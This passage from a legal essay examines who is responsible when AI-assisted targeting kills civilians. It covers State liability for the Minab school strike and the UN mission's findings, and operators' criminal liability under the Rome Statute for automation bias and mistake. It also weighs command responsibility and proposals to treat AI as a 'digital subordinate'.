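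In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs on and around the Ayder school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele, killing 53 civilians. A claims commission set up by the two States was not convinced that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians, and it accepted that the computers of two aircraft might have contained the same wrong target data. It still found Eritrea liable in 2004 because Eritrean personnel had failed to take all feasible precautions. The commission did not have to identify the programmer or pilot who had made the mistake. It used Article 57 as its standard, although Eritrea had never joined the Protocol.

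Responsibility brings a duty to make reparation. Article 91 of the Protocol provides that if a party to a conflict violates the rules, it "shall, if the case demands, be liable to pay compensation". It also makes each party responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces. The United States is not bound by Article 91, but since 1909 it has been a party to the Fourth Hague Convention, which contains almost the same rule. Reparation can also include an acknowledgement of the breach and, if circumstances require, guarantees that it will not happen again. In a case like Minab, such guarantees might mean repairing the database.

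### Does a reasonable mistake prevent a breach?

Suppose planners do everything feasible, honestly and reasonably conclude that a school is a barracks, and attack it. Lawyers disagree about whether the planners' State has broken the law.

One side argues that the State has broken the law even if the attack was a mistake. Article 52 prohibits attacks on civilian objects and makes no exception for mistakes. The International Law Commission's articles list the circumstances that can excuse a breach, such as consent, self-defence and force majeure, and mistake is not among them. On this view, a State that chooses to use force should answer for its errors, because the families in the school were not responsible for them.

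The other side replies that the rules on attacks already allow for reasonable mistakes, so no separate excuse is needed. Article 57 requires only what is feasible, and the duty to cancel an attack begins when the mistake "becomes apparent". Article 41 protects people whose condition attackers recognise or should recognise. If every mistaken strike were a breach, a commander could follow all these rules and still put the State in breach. This reading fits the Protocol's wording better, although it leaves victims of a reasonable mistake without a claim to compensation under this body of law.

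An honest mistake should excuse a State only if it is also reasonable. Otherwise, a State could protect itself by keeping its forces ignorant, and the duty to verify would mean little. Both sides of the debate would therefore find a breach if a State made a mistake because it skipped a feasible check.

Foreclosed choices can also lead to a mistake that is reasonable for each person but unreasonable for the State. A missile crew may reasonably trust coordinates from headquarters, and an officer at headquarters may have some reason to trust the intelligence agency's code. But an analyst employed by the same State had noticed in 2019 that the building had changed. The Commission's articles attribute conduct to States, and they contain no rule that attributes every employee's knowledge to the State. A court may not need such a rule, because if it was feasible to connect the analyst's tool to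 the targeting database, or to require the analyst to report the change to whoever maintained the database, failing to do so is evidence that the State did not do everything feasible.

### The UN mission's findings on Minab

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three experts set up by the Human Rights Council, published its report on 17 September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. In paragraph 126, reproduced in *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026), the mission notes that the United States had not answered its requests for information and that it had no full account of the Pentagon's inquiry.

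According to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*, the mission first attributed the strike to the United States, relying partly on reports of the military's preliminary inquiry and partly on the use of Tomahawk missiles, which no other party to the conflict has. It also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, citing survivors who said it was struck twice. This rules out a stray missile aimed at the neighbouring base, so the case depends on how the school became a target.

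The mission concluded that the failure to update the targeting databases and confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence". The Times of Israel's *UN mission* also quotes its finding that the United States directed the strikes at the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission pointed to the building's school signs and other features visible in public sources before the strike. It interviewed 73 people and examined satellite imagery, photographs and videos. It used the standard of reasonable grounds to believe, which is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction.

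The evidence for a breach of the duty to verify is strong. The United States has not explained why an internet search for the site was not feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) had already reached a similar but more tentative view in March, that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. The mission also cited the government's "deprioritisation" of civilian harm mitigation. On the broad reading of feasibility, the cuts to the civilian-harm teams are part of the breach if they removed a check the forces could otherwise have made, while on the narrow reading those teams were unavailable by February.

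The finding of a war crime is harder to defend. The Opinio Juris essay calls the analysis unconvincing, although its author has no doubt that both the United States and Israel committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, describes it as a finding of reckless failure to verify targets and thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

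One weakness of the finding is that it calls the attack "indiscriminate". The Protocol's definition includes attacks not directed at a specific military objective. The usual examples are shelling a whole town or firing without aiming, but the mission found that the United States had aimed at one building and hit it. The attack could still count as indiscriminate if "directed at a specific military objective" requires attackers first to take proper steps to establish that the objective is military. That reading is possible, but it turns nearly every serious failure to verify a target into an indiscriminate attack, and it needs more defence than a comparison between the building and its label.

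Another weakness is that the mission attributes awareness of a substantial risk to "the US". A State can breach its duties without anyone being aware of the risk, but a war crime needs a person with the required mental element. The planners' reported confidence in the military label suggests that they did not see the risk. The mission may be right that someone knew the databases were unreliable and went ahead anyway, but identifying that person would take evidence the Pentagon has not released.

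The American response did not address these points. The Pentagon said only that its own investigation was continuing, and a White House spokeswoman said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights". The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" purposefully attacked the school, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. He may well be right, but the duty to verify exists mainly to prevent unintended attacks on civilians.

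### Who could make the United States pay?

The mission is an investigative body and cannot order compensation. Iran would also struggle to bring a case before the International Court of Justice, which needs both States' consent. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the treaty of friendship that Iran used in earlier cases ended in 2019. The United States could claim immunity in foreign courts, as Germany did for its forces' wartime acts in Italy, and the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in 2012. The American law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims that arise from combat or abroad. The legal action that Iran announced in November therefore faces serious obstacles before any judge considers whether the planners could have verified the target.

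States have more often paid through negotiated settlements. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. The two governments settled in 1996, with $61.8 million going to the families of the Iranian victims. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building. The United States did not accept legal liability in either case.

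## Can the operator be convicted of a war crime?

A court can convict an operator only if they had the mental element of the crime charged. For attacks on protected people, this usually means knowing the facts that made the attack unlawful. An operator who approved a strike because the software had labelled a civilian as a fighter did not know those facts, so the International Criminal Court (ICC) would probably acquit, even if a more careful person would have noticed the mistake. A State can owe compensation for an attack even if nobody committed a crime.

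This answer is a prediction based on legal texts and cases about other weapons. The legal scholar Marta Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system (*Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*).

### Which operators can the ICC reach?

The ICC tries individuals under a 1998 treaty, the Rome Statute. It has jurisdiction if the accused is a national of a member State or if the crime took place on a member's territory. A non-member can also accept the court's jurisdiction over particular events, and the UN Security Council can refer a situation anywhere in the world. Even then, the court acts only if no State is genuinely investigating or prosecuting the case.

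About 120 States are members of the International Criminal Court, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Australia, but not the United States, Israel, Iran, Russia or China. The court might still have jurisdiction over an Israeli officer who approved names from Lavender, because Palestine joined in 2015 and the court treats Gaza as Palestinian territory, although Israel disputes this. The court has no jurisdiction over the Minab strike for now, because neither Iran nor the attacker's State is a member. Iran could accept jurisdiction, even over past events, but the court could then examine Iranian crimes too. The Security Council could also refer the situation to the court, but the United States could veto the referral. Ukraine joined in 2025 but used a clause in the court's Statute to exclude war crimes by its own nationals for seven years.

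Most operators would therefore be tried in their own country, if they were tried at all. National laws define the mental element differently, so the same operator might be guilty under one country's law and innocent under another's.

### What the Rome Statute requires an operator to know

Article 30 of the Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different rule. The accused must mean to engage in the conduct, must mean to cause the consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and must be aware of any circumstance that makes the conduct criminal. An operator who approves a strike normally means to approve it and expects someone to die, so the case depends on whether the operator knew that the target was a civilian or had surrendered.

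Article 8(2)(b)(i) of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Under the Elements of Crimes, which member States adopted to help the judges interpret the Statute, the prosecution must prove that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack. It does not have to prove that anyone died. The fullest study of how this applies to people who trust machines is Antonio Coco's *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (2023). Coco reports that ICC judges have accepted the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of this intent, but that the accused must at least have known that civilians were present in the area.

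The man in Nardacci's drone scenario was a fighter, so the relevant provision is Article 8(2)(b)(vi), on killing or wounding a combatant who has surrendered. The accused must have been aware of the facts that gave the victim protection. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I is broader because it also covers a surrender the attacker *should* have recognised, so the State may have broken the law even if the operator committed no crime. The operator does not need to know the legal rule. An operator who sees the raised hands but believes that a fighter remains a lawful target until he is handcuffed has misunderstood the law, which is rarely an excuse.

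Article 8(2)(b)(iv) covers attacks on military targets that the attacker knows will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. Under the Elements of Crimes, the accused does not usually need to have personally made a value judgement, such as deciding that treatment was "inhumane". Footnote 37 makes an exception for Article 8(2)(b)(iv), so the attacker must have judged that the harm would be excessive.

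Suppose the software estimates two civilian deaths and the building contains thirty people. An operator who trusts the estimate weighs the military advantage against two deaths and may honestly find them acceptable. Coco thinks automation bias will usually mean the accused never made the judgement that footnote 37 requires. Taken literally, the footnote would also protect an operator who saw an estimate of thirty deaths and did not think about it, though a court might not believe that anyone could approve such a strike without weighing those deaths.

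### Why trusting the machine tends to rule out guilt

Coco's main example is a drone whose software mistakes a civilian car for an enemy military vehicle and prompts its operator to approve a strike. The operator trusts the software and approves. Because they believe the car is military, they do not know that the people in it are civilians, so they lack the knowledge the crime requires and cannot intend to attack civilians. This is true even if the mistaken belief results from automation bias, or complacency.

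Article 32 of the Statute leads to the same result, because a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element. According to Coco, the mistake does not have to be reasonable, but it must be honest. The more unreasonable it looks, the more readily a court may infer that the accused is lying. Research on automation bias could help the defence here, because it shows that sensible people sometimes believe a label even when the evidence against it is in front of them.

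An operator who is wrong about which civilian the software has selected still intends to attack a civilian, so the mistake doesn't help. An operator who notices the software's error and uses it to kill someone has the required intent and knowledge, so Coco's argument applies only to operators who believed the software.

The mistake of fact defence would probably have protected the crew of the Patriot battery in 2003 if the aircraft they shot down had been an airliner. Coco raises this possibility, and on his analysis the crew's belief that they were firing at a missile would rule out any intent to attack civilians. The argument implies that the more thoroughly an army trains its operators to trust a system, the harder it becomes to convict them when the system is wrong. This result is uncomfortable, but it follows closely from the wording of Articles 30 and 32, and a court could avoid it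 only by changing what counts as knowledge.

Operators who supervise a system "on the loop" may have a further defence, because they fail to stop an attack rather than approve it. Bo (2022) explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it is unclear whether the Rome Statute covers such omissions. Most national criminal laws treat a failure to act like an act when the person had a duty to prevent the harm. But the States that negotiated the Statute deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what that implies. Two operators who make the same mistake with the same information could therefore be in different legal positions because one approved the attack and the other failed to stop it.

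### Does it help to prosecute suspicion or risk?

Tim McFarland, a scholar of autonomous weapons and the law, has proposed reading "knowledge" to include wilful blindness. In the definition Coco uses, a person is wilfully blind if they realise that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it so that they can later deny knowing. An operator would meet this definition if they realised that the man on the ground had very probably surrendered and closed the video window so that they could later deny knowing.

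The ICC has not adopted this reading. Coco points out that even if it did, the prosecution might still fail to prove that the operator intended to attack civilians. The proposal also would not cover most cases of automation bias, because wilful blindness requires suspicion and a biased operator has none.

Lavender's reported error rate shows how demanding "highly probable" is. An officer who knows that about 10% of the names are wrong and approves 50 of them in a day will approve about five wrong names on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The officer can be almost certain that the day's work includes a mistake, yet each name is still 90% likely to be correct. A prosecutor could argue that the whole day was one attack, so the officer knew it would hit people who were not militants. Judges are more likely to consider each strike separately.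 Every army knows that some of its attacks will hit the wrong people, so the prosecutor's reasoning would make almost anyone who fights a long war a criminal.

Recklessness covers more cases, because it requires awareness of a risk rather than a fact. Additional Protocol I makes it a serious crime to attack civilians "wilfully". According to the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, "wilfully" covers someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". It does not cover ordinary negligence, in which the person does not think about the risk at all.

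The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this approach in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that sniped at and shelled civilians in Sarajevo. In 2003 the trial judges held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. They also required the prosecution to show that the accused knew, or should have known, that the victims were civilians. Where the victims' status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed they were combatants.

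The officer who knows of Lavender's 10% error rate might be guilty under the commentary's definition, for accepting a known possibility of killing the wrong person. The Galić test is more favourable to that officer, because a reasonable person could believe a label that is right nine times out of ten, but it may be less favourable to an operator who never thought about the risk. Coco concludes that a mistake caused by automation bias can remove awareness of the risk as well as knowledge of the fact, and would then also defeat a charge of recklessness. A prosecutor could reply with the words "should have known". Those words are hard to reconcile with the judges' exclusion of negligence, but they are probably the best available argument against an operator who ignored clear video.

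The ICC has not followed the tribunal. A 2009 decision in the Jean-Pierre Bemba case required awareness close to certainty, and the judges in the 2014 Katanga case also declined to extend liability to people who merely accept a risk, as Zamani explains in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*. An operator who foresaw that the machine might be wrong and went ahead could therefore be guilty under the tribunal's approach but not at the ICC. Coco notes that Jain, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (2021), considers this the real responsibility gap in the ICC system.

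### The drone operator under four standards

The table applies each standard to the three versions of the missing fact in Nardacci's scenario, the man's raised hands. It also includes negligence, which some national laws punish and which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would.

| Standard | Shown: the hands were visible beside the label | Unshown: the system held the images | Uncollected: no sensor recorded the hands |
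|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (Rome Statute) | Guilty only if the operator saw the hands and understood | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Wilful blindness | Guilty if the operator strongly suspected a surrender and avoided looking | Guilty only if the operator had that suspicion and avoided opening the images | Guilty only if the operator had that suspicion and avoided asking for another pass |
| Recklessness | Guilty if the operator thought he might have surrendered and approved anyway | Usually not guilty | Usually not guilty |
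| Negligence | Probably guilty, if there was time to watch | Not guilty, unless a careful operator would have opened the images | Not guilty, unless a careful operator would have asked for another pass |

The standards matter most when the operator was shown the fact. Under the Rome Statute, an operator who watched the video and recognised the surrender is guilty, but one who never looked at it is not, although both could have spared the man. An operator who looked and still believed the label is a harder case. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that surrender depends on visible behaviour, such as raised hands or a white flag, not hidden intentions. If he is right, an operator who watched clear video would struggle to convince a court that they did not know the man was surrendering. Sparrow holds that recognising surrender means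 judging a person's intentions, which would make an honest mistake more plausible.

Lowering the standard changes little when the operator was not shown a fact, unless the operator could have viewed the images. A careful person who saw only a label on the screen would have acted the same way. The result is much the same when the fact was never collected.

The operator's knowledge of the system could change these results. If the training course had explained that the software had no category for surrender, the operator would know that anyone it labelled might be surrendering. Zamani's survey calls striking with only this knowledge "generic risk-taking", the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's term for acting despite a vague awareness that harm is possible. A court would probably want something more specific before convicting, such as a report that fighters in that street had begun to give up. Otherwise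 the operator would be reckless in every strike, including those on fighters who were still shooting.

The recklessness row also depends on a court applying the standard that the Yugoslavia tribunal developed for attacks on civilians to attacks on people who have surrendered. Additional Protocol I gives some reason to doubt that a court would. Its list of grave breaches, the violations that States must prosecute, includes attacking a person "in the knowledge that he is hors de combat". A defence lawyer would argue that this wording requires knowledge, not just suspicion. The operator may therefore be less likely to be convicted of killing someone who has surrendered than of killing a civilian in the same way.

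### Proposals to make conviction easier

Bo has argued since 2021 that the intent required for war crimes in the conduct of hostilities should include some forms of risk-taking. This would cover an operator who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians. But the Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021), which summarises her article, reports her conclusion that even these lower standards would not be met in most cases where people and machines work together. Working with the machine changes what operators perceive, so they may never become aware of the risk.

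Bo also points out in her 2022 article that the Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attacks as a separate war crime, although she thinks they are the violation autonomous weapons are most likely to cause. Judges have treated them as attacks directed against civilians, but an attacker who does not care whom they hit has a different state of mind from one who aims at civilians. An ICC prosecution based on the UN mission's finding on Minab would face this problem.

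Coco suggests that lawmakers consider new offences based on negligence, or even strict liability, which requires no mental element. These offences could carry lower sentences than intentional war crimes. The American legal scholar Jens Ohlin has proposed a narrower offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime. Such offences could encourage operators to check more carefully, but the evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed, as the experiments with pilots showed.

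Other writers want judges to adapt the existing law. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, reject strict liability and propose treating AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators". People who knowingly rely on a system in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely would then be liable as accessories. This could cover the officer who knows Lavender's error rate. But knowing that an outcome is more likely is much weaker than the near-certainty the ICC requires. Article 25 of the Rome Statute also requires a person who aids a crime to act for the purpose of facilitating it, and an officer who hopes every name is correct does not have that purpose.

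In *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, Cho (2026) proposes a legal presumption that commanders who authorise high-risk decision support systems are reckless unless they can show due diligence. She applies it to commanders because they have more power over how a system is used. Extending it to operators would be unfair because they rarely have access to the test results or design documents that would show diligence. The proposal would also face an objection under Article 67 of the Statute, which protects the accused from any reversal of the burden of proof.

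Zamani's survey includes bolder ideas. Paola Gaeta would treat an autonomous weapon as an unwitting intermediary through which a person commits a crime, provided that the person had enough control and foresaw the likely result. Because this approach requires foresight, it does not cover an operator who trusted the system. Gabriel Hallevy suggests that some systems may have an "algorithmic" mental element, seen in patterns of behaviour in their code. A court could then find fault in the machine, but it is hard to see what punishing software would achieve.

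The Rome Statute makes it difficult for judges to extend criminal liability. Article 22 requires them to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused, and it bars them from extending those definitions by analogy. If States want to punish operators for recklessness or negligence, legislating before the strike would be safer and fairer than asking a court to extend the law afterwards.

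### Do machines create a new responsibility gap?

Heller (2023) accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians in ways that no human foresaw, and that nobody will then be criminally responsible. He denies that this is a reason to prohibit them. A soldier who attacks an ambulance, genuinely believing it is a tank, is not guilty of a war crime either, and neither is a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral, believing they are Taliban fighters. For Heller, a responsibility gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists when humans fight.

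The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 supports his account of human error. A gunship crew mistook the hospital, run by Médecins Sans Frontières, for a Taliban-held building, and the attack killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

Heller also answers the worry that so many people contribute to an autonomous weapon that each can blame the others. He imagines a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of police officers. The officer who activated it did not know about the problem, but the programmer who tested it did. Involving more people can therefore raise the chance that at least one of them had guilty knowledge. An operator who keeps using a system after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly claim ignorance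 the next time.

In her reply, Bo accepts that the law already leaves many wartime deaths unpunished but objects to treating this as inevitable. She argues that "mistake" is often a convenient word for failures throughout the targeting process. Drawing on work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, she describes a strike in which the analyst blames the commander's demands, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone can believe someone else was responsible. AI adds more layers to this process.

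She also thinks it is misleading to compare human errors with machine errors, because operators usually work with software and an error in one can force an error in the other. If a system gives the operator only a false label, the operator's mistaken approval results from the system's mistake, and counting it as an ordinary human error would hide the cause.

Heller is right about the legal rule, since an honest mistake excludes intent whether it came from a screen, a map or bad eyesight. But the same rule can excuse more deaths as the number of attacks grows. Suppose soldiers working without AI carry out 100 attacks and make honest mistakes in 10% of them. With AI, they carry out 1,000 and make honest mistakes in 5%. The error rate halves, but the number of mistaken attacks for which nobody is guilty rises from 10 to 50. The responsibility gap is smaller if measured per attack but larger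 if measured over the whole war, and Heller's argument works best per attack.

A soldier who misjudges a vehicle through smoke is also different from an operator whose employer decided not to show the video, because in the operator's case someone made the mistake likely, had time to think about it, and could have prevented it for every operator who used the system. The operator's innocence is therefore a reason to look at earlier decisions, which is Bo's best point. Heller's example of the programmer suggests he might agree.

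In his 2025 answer to Bo, Heller argues that automation bias matters only when the machine is wrong, and he does not return to the responsibility gap. His argument does not help a court much, because in most of the mistaken strikes that come to trial, the machine will have been wrong and the operator will have believed it.

### When the operator takes the blame

Operators may also face too much blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what happened. Bo cites Elish's finding that in aviation, responsibility stayed with pilots while automated systems increasingly controlled the flight.

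A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how this can happen. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, an omission much like the missing surrender category in Nardacci's drone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone before the crash. She was partly to blame, because she could have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road, but no one else faced criminal charges.

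Armed forces can also punish mistakes that are not war crimes. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had moved the unit without realigning its radar, which threw its bearings off by 107 degrees, and that the operator mistook the airliner for an incoming threat. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced the unit's commander to 13 years in prison and nine other people to shorter terms. The victims' families rejected the trial as an attempt to shield senior officials. The official account also accused the unit of firing without permission, which, if true, would mean the commander bore some of the blame.

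For now, the Rome Statute's high standard for the mental element protects operators from being blamed at the ICC for failures they had little control over. It does not protect them from dismissal, a military charge such as dereliction of duty, or public accusations like those Iran's embassy in South Africa made against two American naval officers after Minab. Lowering the standard for war crimes would weaken the protection. A negligence offence could still be fair if courts asked what a careful operator could have discovered with the same screen, procedures and time. Under strict liability, the drone operator who saw only a label would be convicted even though they could not reasonably have discovered the surrender.

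## Can the commander be held responsible?

A commander usually has far more power than the operator over how a targeting system works in practice. Commanders decide where to use it, how many targets a shift must get through and which checks to drop. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, international criminal law holds superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and an operator who believed a false label has usually not committed one. A prosecutor can still charge commanders over their own decisions, but must then prove what they knew.

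### What command responsibility requires

Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets three main conditions for convicting a military commander:

- *Effective control.* The commander had the material ability to prevent or punish crimes by the forces concerned. Real power over them matters more than formal rank.
- *Knowledge.* The commander knew about the crimes, or in the circumstances "should have known" about them, while they were under way or about to happen.
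- *Failure to act.* The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities that could prosecute.

Article 28 demands more of commanders than Article 30 does of operators, because a commander who did not know about a crime can still be guilty if they "should have known" about it. Civilian superiors, such as defence ministers, can be guilty only if they knew about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

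Additional Protocol I contains an older version of the doctrine. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches by their forces and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under Article 86, superiors do not escape "penal or disciplinary responsibility" for a subordinate's breach if they failed to do what was feasible to stop it when they knew of it or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening. Read literally, Article 86 covers only commanders who already had the information, so a commander who told staff not to send error reports might escape responsibility. But the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* warns that superiors who fail to keep themselves informed can also be liable.

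According to the same fact sheet, command responsibility is not strict liability, and the law requires only steps within the commander's power. That limit helped decide the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. In 2016 he became the first person the ICC convicted under Article 28. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country.

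National laws on command responsibility vary. Case Matrix Network's *ICL Guidelines Command Responsibility* found that at least 16 of the court's member States had enacted all or many of Article 28's requirements for military commanders, and that at least 50 others had some provision for punishing superiors.

### The missing crime

Under Article 28, commanders are responsible for "crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court committed by forces" under their control. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that a subordinate must therefore have committed, or been about to commit, a crime with all its elements, including the mental element. If a weapon's autonomy prevents its operator from forming the required intent or knowledge, the operator's superior is not liable under the doctrine of command responsibility either. Her argument concerns autonomous weapons, but it applies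 equally to an operator misled by a decision support system.

In Nardacci's drone scenario, suppose that a commander oversaw the strike. The commander's liability depends on who knew that the man had surrendered.

| Who knew of the surrender | Did the operator commit a crime? | Is the commander liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | Not under Article 28 |
| Only the operator | Yes | Under Article 28, if the commander should have known and failed to act |
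| Only the commander | No | Not under Article 28, but possibly for committing the crime through the operator |
| Both | Yes | Yes, under Article 28 or for a direct part in the crime |

When a system removes a choice, often nobody in the chain of command knows the decisive fact. The table also shows that the doctrine, oddly, does not cover a commander who knew about the surrender and withheld this from the operator.

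Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue by Spadaro's summary that the physical part of the crime is enough, so a commander could be liable for an attack that hits civilians even if no subordinate had a guilty mind. They draw on the rule that a superior may remain liable when a subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind.

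That reply works less well for a human operator, who can form intent but was mistaken. A better answer is that, under the wording of the Statute, attacking civilians is a crime within the court's jurisdiction only if someone does it intentionally. If the operator made an honest mistake, there is no such crime for the commander to have prevented.

### When the commander's own decision is the crime

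A commander who orders or plans an attack can be convicted without using Article 28. Article 25 of the Statute covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". A commander who knows that a building is a school and sends its coordinates to an unsuspecting missile crew could therefore be convicted even though the crew would not be. The prosecution would still have to prove the commander had the full mental element, which would be hard if everyone relied on the same wrong label, as the planners at Minab reportedly did.

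Scharf and Bazzy describe a strike in which the commanders apparently knew about the danger to civilians. In late 2023 Israel used an experimental AI tool to analyse the phone calls of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, and estimate where he was. The military approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would have to destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy present it as an example of how AI complicates accountability, but the software's role was to locate Biari, and the warnings about the buildings came from people. If those warnings reached whoever approved the strike, that person cannot claim that the system hid the danger. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the person had judged the expected deaths to be clearly excessive.

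A commander can also gain knowledge from a system's earlier errors. According to Spadaro, the first time an autonomous weapon malfunctions and causes a violation, its operator may lack the mental element, in which case the superior is not liable either. After that, both are on notice, and the superior may have to withdraw the system until someone has reprogrammed it.

Article 28 also requires the operator to commit a crime, so notice to the commander is not enough. Suppose reviews of 60 drone strikes show that the software labelled surrendering men as threats in three strikes. If the commander hides the reviews, the operators remain innocent and Article 28 does not apply. A prosecutor could charge the commander directly and use the hidden reviews as evidence. But the reviews show only a 5% risk per strike, and Spadaro notes that the ICC's appeals judges have required "virtual certainty".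 The case would be much stronger if the software had made the same mistake with nearly every man who surrendered in one district, and the commander had then ordered another mission there.

The decision to field a system without a safeguard is harder to classify. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that the supposed accountability gap is "overblown". She writes that commanders violate the law if they rely on a system that is worse than the available people at telling civilians from combatants, even if no civilian dies. They must find out how well the system draws that distinction, how often it updates its data and how it weighs new information against old. Anyone who had asked the people running Maven the last two questions before the Minab strike might have learned that Maven depended on a database with very old entries.

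West is right about the commander's duties, but breaching them is not necessarily a crime. Spadaro points out that international law does not criminalise a failure to take precautions in attack, although the State may be responsible for it. West's test is whether the commander reasonably understood the system, authorised a lawful use of it and responded properly when something went wrong. A commander could fail this test through carelessness alone, which is not enough to convict someone of intentionally attacking civilians.

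She also accepts that nobody is criminally liable for an unforeseeable failure of hardware or software. The drone's lack of a surrender category is different because the software worked as designed, and anyone who read the specification could have foreseen the result.

Article 8(2)(b)(xii) of the Rome Statute might cover a commander who knew about the missing category. It makes it a war crime for a commander to declare or order that there shall be no survivors. The crime does not require that anyone die, and it does not depend on what the operators know. A commander might be guilty if they chose the drone because it ignores surrender, but probably not if they used it because no other drone was available and hoped that nobody would surrender.

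### Could software count as a subordinate?

Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat AI systems, including decision support systems, as "digital subordinates". They start from a commander's traditional duties to train subordinates, to intervene when they are about to break the law and to discipline them afterwards. For software, training means building the system to comply with the law, testing it and correcting its errors. Intervening means monitoring it during operations and being able to override or stop it. Discipline falls on the people responsible for the system, because the software is not sentient.

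The commander would be liable under the "should have known" standard. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat operators, procurement officers and developers as commanders, since each has some authority over the system. They believe courts could do all this by adapting existing law, without a new treaty.

The proposal is attractive because a commander who fields a system without testing it resembles one who sends untrained soldiers into a city, and because a "should have known" standard would remove the incentive to stay ignorant. People may also find it natural to think of weapons as similar to soldiers. Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator.

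In her own article, she argues against treating weapons as subordinates. The law of war imposes duties on people, as the Pentagon's manual also states, so a weapon cannot breach them. The ICC's signs of effective control include the power to promote, remove or discipline members of a force, which makes little sense for a machine. Commanders can withdraw an autonomous weapon or limit where it operates, as they can with any weapon, but they cannot punish it or refer it to a prosecutor. Since effective control includes the ability to punish, she concludes that the required relationship between commander and subordinate does not exist.

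Scharf and Bazzy would respond by disciplining the humans behind the system, but this undermines the analogy. If a programmer is at fault, a court must ask whether the programmer committed a crime and was under the commander's control. Many programmers work for private suppliers, so the commander may have no power over them. If no human had the mental element the crime requires, there is still no crime, because Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no intent.

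The analogy fits decision support systems even less well than autonomous weapons, because an autonomous weapon carries out the attack itself. Lavender put names on a list, which is not a war crime whether a person or a machine does it, and people then decided whether to attack.

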